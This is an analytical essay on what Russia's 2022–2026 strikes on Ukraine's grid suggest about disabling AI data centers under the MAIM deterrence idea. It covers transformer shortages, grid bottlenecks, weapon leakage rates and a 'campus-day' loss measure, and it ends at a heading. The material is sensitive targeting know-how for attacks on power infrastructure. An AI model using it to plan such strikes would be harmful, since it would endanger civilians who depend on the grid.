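# What Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid show about disabling AI data centers

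## The question and the electrical basics behind it

An AI campus is a site of one or more data centers built to train or run artificial intelligence models. It draws hundreds of megawatts, and some planned sites would draw several gigawatts. A state that wanted to halt work at a rival's campus could try to destroy the buildings and computers or cut the electricity. Would cutting the electricity stop the work, and for how long? Direct evidence is scarce, and the closest comparison is Ukraine, where Russia has struck power plants, substations and large transformers since October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* (2024) calls the case a "singular example" of defense against sustained attack on infrastructure by a capable adversary.

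### Where the question comes from

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, so rivals would treat a bid for sole control as a threat to their survival and sabotage it before it succeeded. The paper argues that sabotage is relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in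 a MAIM standoff.

MAIM is only loosely parallel to nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by pointing out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before its developer benefits from it. They also set MAIM the modest goal of holding off destabilizing development "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They argue that sabotage is feasible partly because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground.

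That argument is about buildings, but Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, interprets the proposal as also covering strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Delaney lists possible actions in rising order of severity, with covert damage to grid connections near the bottom and missile strikes on data centers and grid infrastructure further up. For the purposes of his argument, he counts sabotage only if it delays the target country's AI development by at least six months. The threshold is his choice, but it is useful here because a blackout of a few days would fall far short of it.

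The idea of striking data centers is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces it to a 2023 op-ed in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted the parties to an international moratorium to be willing to destroy a violator's data center from the air. The idea has since reached mainstream security policy. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that US policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how the United States might act to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The study ranks attack with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Commercial data centers have already been damaged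 in the Gulf, by Iranian attacks in March 2026.

Critics of MAIM doubt that a state would risk war by carrying out such strikes. That dispute is mostly about whether states would be willing to act. The electrical question is narrower, and it matters to both sides because a threat to cut the power deters a state only as much as the resulting delay would hurt it.

### From power plant to user

Electricity from a central power plant reaches its users through transmission, substations and distribution, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The transmission grid carries power over long distances at high voltage. Substations, where lines meet, raise or lower the voltage. The distribution grid then carries the power the last few kilometers at voltages that a University of Washington brief describes as safer for homes and businesses.

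Transmission lines run at high voltage to reduce the power lost as heat. A line delivers power equal to voltage times current, P = VI, and loses I²R as heat, where R is the wire's resistance, so the loss equals P²R/V². If the voltage rises tenfold and the delivered power stays the same, the current falls to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. A country could not economically move the output of a large power plant several hundred kilometers at household voltage.

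Transformers change the voltage. A transformer usually has two coils of wire around a shared iron core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a changing magnetic field in the core, which induces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of turns in the two coils, so a transformer with 1,000 turns in the first coil and 100 in the second lowers 110 kilovolts to 11. Ukraine's transmission grid links its high-voltage levels with autotransformers, which are large transformers whose two sides share part of a single coil. This design saves metal when the two voltages are fairly close.

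Small transformers are mass-produced, but most large ones are not, because each has to fit the two voltages it joins, the power it will carry, the behavior of the surrounding network and its site. Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites a count of more than 80,000 transformer types in the US power system. The count covers all sizes, but it helps explain why manufacturers seldom have the right large unit in stock and why a unit from one substation may not suit another.

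Waits for new transformers are long, though estimates differ. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), from the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), gives two to four years from order to delivery, up from months as recently as 2020. One US factory quoted five years. Utility Dive reports an estimate of 80 to 120 weeks for larger units from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and one of three to six years for transmission-scale units from an executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy. Some of the gap is probably because the sources define "large" differently. Utilities attribute the delays to limited factory capacity and shortages of labor and materials, according to *Electricity Grid* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Prices for both large and small units rose roughly 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the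 Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*.

All of these waits are for American orders in peacetime. A country under attack may have spares, accept second-hand units from abroad or persuade a manufacturer to fill its order sooner. The order time is therefore a fair guess at how long a replacement takes only when nothing is in reserve. The country had stockpiled spare equipment before the invasion, and the Congressional Research Service counts those stocks among the reasons Ukraine's grid held up.

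A grid can lose a transformer without anyone losing power. Transmission lines form a mesh, with more than one path between most points, so when one line fails, another takes over its load, according to the NEED Project (2024), an energy-education group. This happens automatically because current divides among all available paths according to their resistance. When one path is cut, the flow on the others rises almost at once. The other paths need enough spare capacity to carry the extra flow, so grid operators commonly plan by the N−1 rule, which requires that nothing else overload when any single line, transformer or generator is out of service.

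Several losses at once can exceed what the rule covers. Protective switches then disconnect overloaded equipment to protect it, which pushes more current onto the equipment that remains, and the failure can spread across a region. To prevent this, operators deliberately cut power to some users, often in rotation, until demand fits what the damaged grid can carry. A large grid is also more stable, because many generators running in step over a wide area can absorb a sudden loss that would make a small system collapse. The Congressional Research Service infers that Russia was trying to remove this advantage by breaking Ukraine's grid into small, less stable islands.

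The distribution grid has less of this protection. Many of its lines branch outward like a tree, so a fault on one branch cuts power to everyone beyond the fault until a crew repairs it or an operator switches them to a neighboring branch. But each branch serves relatively few people.

### The campus as an electrical customer

A conventional data center might need 20 megawatts or more, about as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt AI campus uses as much as 750,000 to a million homes. Existing sites are already approaching that scale. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimated the demand of eleven frontier AI data centers in the United States and China. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data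 centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives two of these outside estimates, 295 and 751 megawatts. Vogt and Kollars also list proposals for 7 to 11 gigawatts, though these are better evidence of developers' ambitions than of what will get built.

Ukraine's electricity generation in 2022 peaked at 21.3 gigawatts, on a January day before the invasion. A one-gigawatt campus would have taken just under 5% of that peak, and an 11-gigawatt campus more than half. The Congressional Research Service's account of the Ukrainian grid includes no single customer of that kind. The blackouts it describes affected households, each of which needs about a kilowatt. A grid operator with 50 spare megawatts can therefore restore power to tens of thousands of homes, but could supply only a twentieth of a one-gigawatt campus.

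The campus also differs in when it uses power. Household demand rises in the evening and falls at night, which leaves spare capacity that a grid operator can use. An AI campus draws nearly the same amount at three in the morning as at noon, because its chips are expensive and bring in no revenue when idle, and the cooling has to run whenever the chips do. Rotating cuts spread a shortage tolerably among homes but work badly for an AI campus. Four hours on and four hours off would halve its output even if every restart were instant.

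An ordinary distribution line cannot supply a load this large. To deliver 300 megawatts at 12 kilovolts, a typical voltage for local lines, each of the three wires of a standard supply would have to carry about 14,400 amperes. At 138 kilovolts, each would carry about 1,250. Utilities therefore connect big industrial customers to higher-voltage lines above the distribution grid. ENMAX, a Canadian utility, supplies them at 69 to 138 kilovolts. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest AI campuses to have dedicated power and transmission lines. Usually, a substation serves the campus alone, and its large transformers lower the voltage for the buildings.

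A campus can therefore lose grid power for two reasons. The grid as a whole may run short, so that the operator has no power to send. Or the campus's own connection may be out of service while the rest of the grid is working, in which case the mesh upstream is little help. Ukraine's experience is mostly evidence about grid-wide shortages. It applies less directly to dedicated connections, through its lessons about spares, repair times and physical protection. A campus that loses grid power may still have electricity, since many have backup generators and some have their own power plants.

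### Restoration, repair and the campus-day

How long the grid takes to recover depends on whether recovery means restoration or repair. Restoration means getting electricity to users again by any route, while repair means returning the damaged equipment to service or replacing it. An operator can restore power to a city within hours by routing it around a wrecked substation that may still be out of service a year later.

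Ukraine kept critical services running through the first winters of the campaign while losing equipment it could not quickly replace. According to a United Nations assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service, available generating capacity fell 51% between early 2022 and April 2023. The grid did not collapse, though households had long blackouts. Demand had dropped by roughly 40% after the invasion, which must have helped a lot. An operator trying to keep a data center campus running would get no such drop in demand.

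When operators restore power by bypassing damaged equipment instead of repairing it, they use up some of the slack that the N−1 rule is meant to preserve, so the next loss is more likely to cut off users' power. Counting destroyed transformers will therefore overstate an attack's immediate effect, while counting hours without power can understate how fragile the system has become.

For an AI campus the quantity of interest is lost work, and a convenient unit for it is the campus-day: one day of a campus's full computing output. If u is the fraction of full output that the campus achieves on a given day, the loss that day is 1 − u, and the total is the sum over all the days of disruption:

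lost campus-days = Σ(1 − u) + w

The last term, w, is work the campus has to redo, also measured in campus-days. A training run that stops abruptly resumes from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and loses any work done since. The campus loses ten campus-days plus w whether it has ten days of total blackout or twenty days at half power.

Lost campus-days are not the same as delay to an AI project. If a developer has ten equal campuses and one loses power for a year, the loss is 365 campus-days, but the developer still has nine tenths of its computing and can move the most urgent work. Delaney's six-month threshold would correspond to about 180 campus-days only for a project that depended entirely on one site. Repair time is also different from campus-days lost. If a destroyed transformer takes three years to replace but the campus is back at full power by another route on the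 fifth day, the loss is four campus-days and w, and the three years matter only if something else fails in the meantime.

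## What Russia struck and what stopped working, 2022–2026

For the first seven months of its full-scale invasion, Russia mostly left Ukraine's electricity system alone. The Kennan Institute argues in an early 2025 review of the campaign that Russia expected a quick victory and had little reason to wreck infrastructure it meant to control. Russian forces instead struck fuel depots and refineries, and captured power plants as they advanced. *Holding the Grid* (2026), a playbook from the Ukrainian non-governmental organization DiXi Group, treats these months as the first of six phases in the attacks on the energy sector. Ukraine lost generating capacity, but it also lost industrial customers and millions of residents. The plants it still controlled could therefore meet demand until October 2022, according to the United Nations Development Programme's damage assessment, *Towards a Green Transition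 of the Energy Sector in Ukraine* (2023).

### The transmission grid, October 2022 to March 2023

After a Ukrainian offensive in the Kharkiv region that September, Russia turned to coordinated missile and drone strikes on the power system, mainly on substations. In open data covering the first year of the invasion, the Congressional Research Service found 585 attacks on electricity assets, of which 566 were on the networks that carry power and 19 were on power plants. The count gives a damaged local line the same weight as a destroyed major substation, so it is better evidence of what Russia hit than of how much damage it did. DiXi Group infers that Russia wanted to cause outages in many regions at once and slow the recovery by hitting bottlenecks. This is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's view that Russia was trying to break the grid into islands.

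By the end of 2022, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 key high-voltage substations in government-held territory, according to UNDP and the World Bank's *Ukraine Energy Damage Assessment* (2023). Russia had hit more than half of them more than once. UNDP's later report raises the figure to 42 and calls them transformers, but the assessment's table counts substations, each of which can hold several transformers. The assessment estimated that Ukraine needed about 60 autotransformers to restore the grid's full capacity. Between January and April 2023, Russia hit 22 high-voltage substations, only one of them for the first time.

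The worst day was 23 November 2022, when the grid broke apart and Ukraine briefly lost nearly all its electricity supply. The longer shortage disrupted daily life more. From 10 October to the end of December, the average household spent a total of five weeks without power, or about 42% of the time, according to an estimate based on data from Ukrenergo, the state grid operator.

Figures for lost generating capacity combine the effects of strikes and occupation. The Congressional Research Service reports that available capacity fell from 37.6 to 13.6 gigawatts during 2022. UNDP and the World Bank report a fall from 36.0 to 13.9 gigawatts, though their starting figure excludes some small plants. They attribute the whole drop to missile and drone damage, but in the same passage they say that about 10 gigawatts of capacity was in occupied territory, including the six-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear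 plant. Occupation would then account for nearly half of the drop. Some of the rest was idle but undamaged. Of 75 power units that Ukrenergo reviewed, 22 had stopped because of problems with gas or coal supplies, compared with six destroyed and 16 damaged.

By the end of April 2023 available capacity had recovered to 18.3 gigawatts. UNDP's figures for that date allow a rough split by type of plant and cause:

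| Type of plant | Early 2022 (GW) | April 2023 (GW) | Loss (GW) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 13.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | Occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant |
| Thermal power plants | 14.3 | 4.6 | 9.7 | Strikes and fighting 6.6, occupation 3.1 |
| Combined heat and power | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Mixed |
| Hydroelectric | 6.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | Mixed |
| Total | 37.6 | 18.3 | 19.3 | |

The combined heat and power row was calculated by subtraction from UNDP's total for all thermal generation, and the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The totals appear to exclude wind and solar, which fell from 8.1 to 6.2 gigawatts. On these figures, occupation accounted for at least 9.2 gigawatts of the lost capacity, again nearly half. A state striking a distant rival's AI campus would presumably capture no power plants, so only the remaining losses are a guide to what it could achieve.

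The shortage had mostly ended by mid-February, and the operator imposed no scheduled cuts in March and April. Repairs, better air defense, fewer attacks, spring floods that filled the hydroelectric reservoirs, and electricity consumption a third below its 2021 level all helped. The Kennan Institute counts 11 large attacks on the power system in 2022 and five in 2023. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 disrupted the supply of cooling water to nearby power plants, but the dam's own hydroelectric plant was already out of use under occupation. Ukraine got through the winter of 2023–24 with its power supply almost intact.

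### Power plants, 2024

Russia resumed large attacks on 22 March 2024 and carried out 13 by the end of the year. In the first half of the year, it targeted every thermal and hydroelectric plant in Ukraine, according to the Kennan Institute. Olga Khakova and three co-authors, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe this as a shift from disrupting the power supply to destroying generating capacity. They connect the campaign to a long-standing Russian military concept in which massed long-range strikes paralyze a country's infrastructure and force it to surrender without a battlefield breakthrough.

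Khakova and her co-authors report that one three-month wave of strikes removed roughly nine gigawatts of capacity, about half of Ukraine's winter peak demand of 18.5 gigawatts. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, also found nine gigawatts lost since March, some of it completely destroyed, according to the Odessa Journal. DiXi Group estimates that about ten gigawatts were destroyed or damaged. These similar figures probably aren't independent, since anyone counting damaged plants in wartime Ukraine has to rely largely on the same officials and companies.

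The Kennan Institute calls the nine-gigawatt loss temporary and reports that energy companies repaired about four gigawatts of thermal and hydroelectric plants, which would leave about five gigawatts missing. Adding the nine gigawatts to the losses of 2022 would count some capacity twice, because some of the plants hit in 2024 had already been damaged and repaired.

Ukraine had prolonged blackouts in the summer of 2024, when demand is normally below its winter peak. It avoided major blackouts the following winter despite continued attacks, partly because of repairs, stronger defenses, and mild weather that kept demand down.

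In the second half of 2024 Russia also resumed striking the transmission grid, including the equipment that carries imports from Europe. About half of Ukraine's high-voltage substations had been damaged by then, barely more than the 44% at the end of 2022, according to a study by Ihor Piddubny and Dmytro Goriunov of the Kyiv School of Economics that the Kyiv Post summarized. This share is a poor measure of how intense the later attacks were, because repeat strikes on the same substation don't raise it. The same study put damage to privately owned thermal plants at 80%.

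### Gas, cities and small substations, 2025–26

Early in 2025 Russia shifted its main effort to gas production, storage and pipelines. DiXi Group suggests it did so because the power system had kept working through three years of strikes and Ukraine's gas stores were unusually low. Some of these attacks temporarily stopped 40–50% of daily gas production, according to government estimates. They affected electricity indirectly, since gas fuels some of Ukraine's power plants along with much of its heating and industry.

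Strikes on Ukraine's power system increased again that autumn, many of them near the front line and the Russian border. *Ukraine has survived new attacks on its energy sector* (2025), a data report by the Ukrainian news outlet Texty.org.ua, mapped the attacks from August to October. Texty.org.ua favors the explanation that Russia was destroying whatever it could reach, and that the border regions were easiest to reach. This is simpler than a theory widely held at the time, that Russia wanted to split the grid in two along the Dnipro river, leaving the east without working plants and the west with power it could not deliver. Strikes on 22 October against thermal plants in central and western Ukraine support the simpler explanation, because a plan to split the grid would have left those plants running. The maps draw on local and official Telegram channels and probably miss some strikes, but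 they cover enough to show that the east was not the only target.

Nizhyn, in the Chernihiv region, and Shostka were among the worst-hit towns. Attacks on the substation serving Nizhyn nearly cut off the town's power. Ukraine as a whole had scheduled outages that autumn, but Texty.org.ua did not consider them severe.

From October 2025 Russia combined strikes on gas facilities, substations and power plants with strikes on the large plants that heat cities. Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026) reports that people in major cities lost power for up to 18 hours a day that winter, in the coldest weather for years. Such outages can do lasting harm. DiXi Group, using Kyiv as its example, explains that water and heating at first come back when the power does, but past a certain point pipes and other equipment fail faster than crews can repair them, and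 restoring the electricity no longer restores those services.

If an AI campus with no generation of its own lost power for 18 hours a day, it would lose at least three quarters of a campus-day each day. It would take about 240 such days to lose 180 campus-days, the equivalent of Delaney's six-month threshold for a project that depends on one site. Blackouts in Ukrainian cities reached 18 hours a day at the upper end, over a single winter.

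The Reuters report also describes a shift toward smaller targets. The Centre for Information Resilience, a research group in London, verified strikes on Ukraine's energy system by working out where videos of them had been filmed. From October 2025 to April 2026, 58% of the strikes it verified hit small substations, which mainly serve local distribution, up from 31% in the same months a year earlier. Russia had many more drones by then and no longer needed to save them for major sites. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs the Energy Research Centre in Kyiv, estimates that Ukraine has 115 to 120 high-voltage substations to protect, but more than 3,000 smaller transformers.

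The method behind the 58% may overcount small substations, because residents are more likely to film a strike in a town than one at a remote transmission site. That bias would affect both years, though, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The figure also measures the share of strikes rather than the share of lost supply. An investigator at the Centre told Reuters that hitting a distribution substation has no large effect on the wider grid, even if tens of thousands of people lose power. The major strikes that continued alongside the small ones therefore probably contributed more to the long outages in the cities.

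Cost estimates have grown with each phase. In 2023 UNDP cited a World Bank figure of more than $10 billion in damage to power, gas, heating and coal mining. By May 2026 the Bank's damage estimate for the energy sector had reached about $25 billion, with rebuilding expected to cost over $90 billion. The rebuilding figure isn't a measure of what Russia destroyed. The Kyiv School of Economics' 2024 rebuilding estimate of $50.5 billion, for example, included the cost of replacing old plants with modern ones.

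### Autumn 2026

Russia renewed its mass attacks at the end of summer 2026. By 21 November, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September, and substations that route power across several regions were among the main targets, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at the British defense institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia aimed to cause cumulative economic damage and "urban destabilization".

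On 3 November Russia hit substations, transmission equipment and power plants in ten regions, the biggest attack on the energy system that year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, had to halt generation at three thermal plants. On the night of 10–11 November, Russia struck six major substations in four regions, cutting power to customers in eight regions, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine*. Kyiv switched off its streetlights to save electricity for essential services.

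Another mass attack on 20 November cut power to parts of Kyiv and ten regions. It also forced nuclear plants to reduce output until crews could repair the networks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*. Kharchenko told the newspaper that he did not yet see a significant effect on the system, although officials had not published the extent of the damage.

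By 30 November most regions had hourly outage schedules. The ministry separately limited how much power each industrial business could draw, according to UNN's *Russia attacked energy infrastructure in six regions*. These limits would probably have applied to an AI campus in Ukraine. Three regions also had emergency cuts because of damaged equipment and falling voltage on the high-voltage grid. Voltage tends to fall when too few lines carry too much power.

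Russia attacked again on the night of 4 December, hitting a power plant in the Kharkiv region and high-voltage substations in the Kyiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, according to UNN's *Russia launched massive attack on energy infrastructure and struck logistics facilities* (2026). *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for that day. This probably means that rotating cuts applied at all hours, not that most of the country had no electricity all day.

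DTEK restored power to nearly eight million households in November, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). That total covers Kyiv and four regions and almost certainly counts many households more than once. It is better evidence of frequent outages than of long ones. It is hard to say whether the damage was worse than in 2024, because the autumn reports mostly count sites, regions and households rather than lost gigawatts.

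### Grid or power plants?

Khakova and her co-authors argue that the first phase disappointed Russia because transmission networks have built-in redundancy. Engineers bypassed wrecked substations and took parts from damaged equipment, so Russia turned to power plants, which take far longer to rebuild. DiXi Group, by contrast, finds that in several episodes the grid, rather than generation, limited supply because plants could produce more power than the network could deliver.

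Evidence from the first winter partly supports each side. In October 2022 an adviser to the Ukrainian government said that the country still generated enough power but could no longer carry it to consumers. The breakup of 23 November also followed strikes aimed mainly at the grid. Redundancy prevented neither the breakup nor five weeks of outages for the average household. Still, supply had recovered by the spring, even though the operator had not restored the grid's full capacity and expected hardly any new equipment before the following winter. Bypasses must explain much of the recovery. But Russia was also attacking less by then, and demand was low, so Khakova's explanation is incomplete.

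The argument fits 2024 better. Russia concentrated on power plants that spring, and the summer's blackouts came from a shortage of generation. DiXi Group's own account of the year supports this. It is harder to establish that Russia changed targets because the bypasses had worked, since the argument for that motive rests on timing. Khakova and her co-authors also overstate the difference in repair times when they write that a damaged substation takes days to repair and a destroyed turbine hall takes years. Companies returned about four gigawatts of damaged plants to service during 2024, while some substations needed large transformers that take months or years to obtain.

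Russia was striking transmission again within months, and in autumn 2026 substations were again among its main targets. This does not fit well with a single shift from grid to generation. On 20 November 2026 nuclear plants had to cut output because the damaged network could not take all their power, which is the kind of constraint DiXi Group describes. Russia may have returned to the grid because it had more drones and could hit more sites, because damage to power plants had made the remaining grid connections more important, or for both reasons.

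DiXi Group describes the campaign as a whole better, mainly because it claims less. Its point about the grid holds for late 2022 and autumn 2026, even if the grid was not the main problem in summer 2024. Khakova and her co-authors are right that lost generation tends to produce a longer shortage. A campus that depended on the national grid would be exposed to both sudden network failures and long shortages, and would need to prepare differently for each.

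### What Russia did not achieve

In more than four years Russia has not produced a lasting nationwide blackout. It came closest on 23 November 2022, when the grid collapsed for part of the day. The Congressional Research Service's judgment that Ukraine prevented a wholesale collapse is still fair for the campaign as a whole. The attacks have also not achieved the political aim that Khakova and her co-authors describe. In April 2023 the Institute for the Study of War called the first winter's campaign a strategic failure because it had not forced Ukraine to negotiate, and later phases have not forced Ukraine to capitulate.

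Cyberattacks have added little to the physical damage. One in 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers for a matter of hours, and another in 2016 caused no major reported outage. Ukrainian authorities detected and stopped a third in April 2022, after it had reached nine substations.

Nuclear power was an important reason Ukraine could restore electricity after the strikes. Its three remaining nuclear plants had suffered no significant damage by April 2023, and the Kennan Institute reported in early 2025 that they were still producing half of the country's electricity. Russia repeatedly struck the network around them, and their output fell when lines failed, but the reactors could return to full power once crews repaired the connections. An attacker willing to risk a nuclear accident, or one facing a country that depended on other kinds of power plants, might have kept the power off for longer.

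## How many drones and missiles the damage took

The damage took thousands of weapons, most of which never reached a target. Russia used about 12,700 drones and 2,900 missiles in at least 64 mass attacks on the energy sector in the four years to February 2026, according to a DiXi Group count reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia massively shells energy sector over 60 times in 4 years* (2026). It used about 2,800 of these weapons in 2022–24 and about 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026, so the monthly average rose roughly ninefold.

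These totals leave out some strikes on the energy sector and probably include many weapons aimed at something else. DiXi Group counts only attacks that the energy ministry or Ukrenergo officially called massive, so it omits the local strikes that happen almost daily near the front. It takes the number of weapons from the Ukrainian Air Force's nightly reports, which cover everything Russia launched, whatever the target.

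Most of the growth came from drones, chiefly Shaheds, small drones that carry a warhead and crash into their target. Re: Russia's *Missile Imbalance* (2025) calculates that Russia launched an average of 67 drones and 6.1 missiles a day at Ukraine in autumn 2024, and 167 drones and 6.8 missiles a day in autumn 2025. For October 2026, the Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat gave totals that average about 280 drones and 19 missiles a day, according to 24 Kanal's *В Военно-воздушных силах поразили количеством запущенных Россией дронов и ракет* (2026). Almost half of those drones had jet engines, and more than half of the missiles were Banderols, a new type of small, cheap cruise missile.

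### From launches to lost supply

Accounts of the strikes often confuse four quantities: the weapons launched, the weapons that air defense failed to stop, the sites hit, and the electricity supply lost. Air defense stops most weapons by shooting them down or jamming their navigation. Some of the rest miss or crash, and several may hit the same site, so the number of sites hit is usually smaller still. The supply lost depends on what those sites did and whether the rest of the grid can take over.

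In the first winter of strikes, Russia fired more than 1,200 missiles and drones at key energy facilities and more than 250 of them hit, or about one in five, according to Ukrenergo figures in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrenergo sums up most difficult heating season in Ukraine's history* (2023). The energy ministry counted more than 1,000 weapons and 270 hits, according to Ukrinform's *Russia launched over 1,000 drones, missiles at Ukraine's energy infrastructure since Oct*. Many of the hits were on facilities that had already been struck. By late February 2023, Ukraine's Prosecutor General had counted 255 successful strikes on 112 energy facilities, an average of just over two each, according to Euromaidan Press (2023).

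The last step, from hits to lost supply, varies most. On 23 November 2022, Russia fired 78 missiles and drones and hit at least 16 energy facilities, and nearly the whole system failed, according to *Surviving the winter* (2022), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. On 9 March 2023, Russia fired 95 missiles and eight drones, yet Ukraine had no national shortage and most of the country had power back within hours. OSW's *Russia shows its frustration* (2023) attributes the difference largely to longer gaps between attacks and to Western equipment. The March attack also spared conventional power plants, and mild weather had reduced demand.

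The grid has also failed when Russian strikes were not the immediate cause. On 31 January 2026 two lines failed, and the failure spread because earlier attacks had left the system so weak. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII*, part of a monthly series by the freelance analyst Marcus Welsch, reports that more than a million households in Kyiv lost power. Counting only the weapons fired that night would leave out the years of accumulated damage that caused the blackout.

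### One attack in detail: 20 November 2026

Ukraine's Air Force counted 84 cruise missiles and 404 drones in the mass attack of 20 November 2026 and said air defense had stopped 79 of the missiles and 380 of the drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense forces shoot down 82 out of 84*. By that count, 29 of the 488 weapons, or about 6%, got through. Of those 29, 21 were jet-powered drones, from a total of 123. Three of the other 281 drones, which included decoys, got through.

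The 6% excludes ballistic missiles, which are faster and much harder to intercept, so it is too low for the attack as a whole. The Air Force reported shooting down three ballistic missiles without saying how many Russia had fired. Ihnat's preliminary estimate was up to 20, according to UA.News' *Russia launched one of its most powerful attacks on Ukraine*. If Russia fired 20, then 17 got through, and 46 of all 508 weapons, or about 9%, would have gotten through. Ballistic missiles would have made up more than a third of those 46.

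Even these figures were provisional, because several drones were still in the air when the Air Force published them. Some of the 24 it had not stopped may therefore have come down later without hitting anything. Glavcom's *Росія атакувала Україну сотнями дронів і ракет* also reports that the announcement put the number of targets stopped at 372 in one sentence, but its itemized figures added up to 462.

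The Air Force recorded strikes at 23 locations and falling debris at ten more. Not all of the 23 were energy sites. In Kryvyi Rih, for example, drones damaged a gas station and cut power to part of the city, according to UA.News. Officials reported the outages by region but did not say how many gigawatts were lost or for how long. The available figures therefore cover the weapons used (488, plus the ballistic missiles), the number that got through (between 29 and 46) and the locations hit (23), but not the amount of supply lost.

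In January 2026, Russia launched 4,442 drones, 76 ballistic missiles and 61 cruise missiles. Welsch counts 820 that got through, or 18%, about three times the 6% of 20 November. The monthly figure includes ballistic missiles and many smaller raids, some on places near the front where air defense has little time to react. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that the share of drones hitting their targets fell to about 5% in some large raids deep into Ukraine, but was 40–50% in attacks of 100–200 drones a day.

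Smaller attacks can also hit nearly as many places as very large ones. On 26 November 2026, six days after the mass attack, Russia launched 113 drones and some ballistic missiles. Air defense stopped 87 of the drones, but the Air Force recorded hits at 20 locations, according to UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026).

Lost supply also doesn't rise and fall with the number of weapons that get through each month. More got through in December 2025 (1,052) than in January (820), but the January outages were worse. By 15 January the power system could supply about 11 gigawatts when consumption was around 18, according to DiXi Group. Welsch attributes the worse outages to better-targeted missile strikes and to short gaps between attacks, which held up repairs. Severe cold and damage from earlier months must have contributed too.

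### Leakage by type of weapon

Leakage rates differ greatly between weapons, which a single overall rate doesn't show. In the table below, the January and July figures come from Welsch and from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The October row combines Ihnat's launch totals with the interceptions reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), and excludes reconnaissance and short-range battlefield drones.

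| Month in 2026 | Drones launched | Drone leakage | Cruise missiles launched | Cruise missile leakage | Ballistic missiles launched | Ballistic missile leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,442 | 17% | 61 | 38% | 76 | about 60% |
| July | 4,861 | 13% | 253 | 32% | 123 | 72% |
| October | about 8,700 | about 18% | about 440 | about 58% | about 150 | over 90% |

The October figures are rough because Ihnat rounded his totals. The cruise missile counts may not be comparable over time, since about 360 of the 440 in October were Banderols.

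The rise in ballistic missile leakage is probably real. Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system to stop ballistic missiles and is short of its PAC-3 interceptors. The interception rate had already fallen to 17% in April, from an average of 37% in the first quarter, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), which helps publish Welsch's series. The foundation links the fall to heavy use of PAC-3 interceptors during the Iran conflict. According to Welsch, by summer Russia had also made its missiles descend more steeply, which makes them harder to intercept.

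The share of Russian drones that get through Ukraine's defenses has both fallen and risen. In spring 2026 Ukraine began using many more interceptor drones, small drones that chase and destroy other drones, and stopped a growing share of the attackers. Russia then turned to jet-powered models. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions widened again. By October Ukraine was stopping 89% of conventional Shahed-type drones but only 66% of the jet-powered ones, according to *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (UA.News, 2026).

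Leakage is a poor measure of destruction unless it accounts for how much explosive each weapon carries. In the July figures, drones made up nearly four fifths of the weapons that got through, but Welsch estimates from warhead sizes that they accounted for only 28% of the destructive power.

### Why there is no fixed number of weapons per substation

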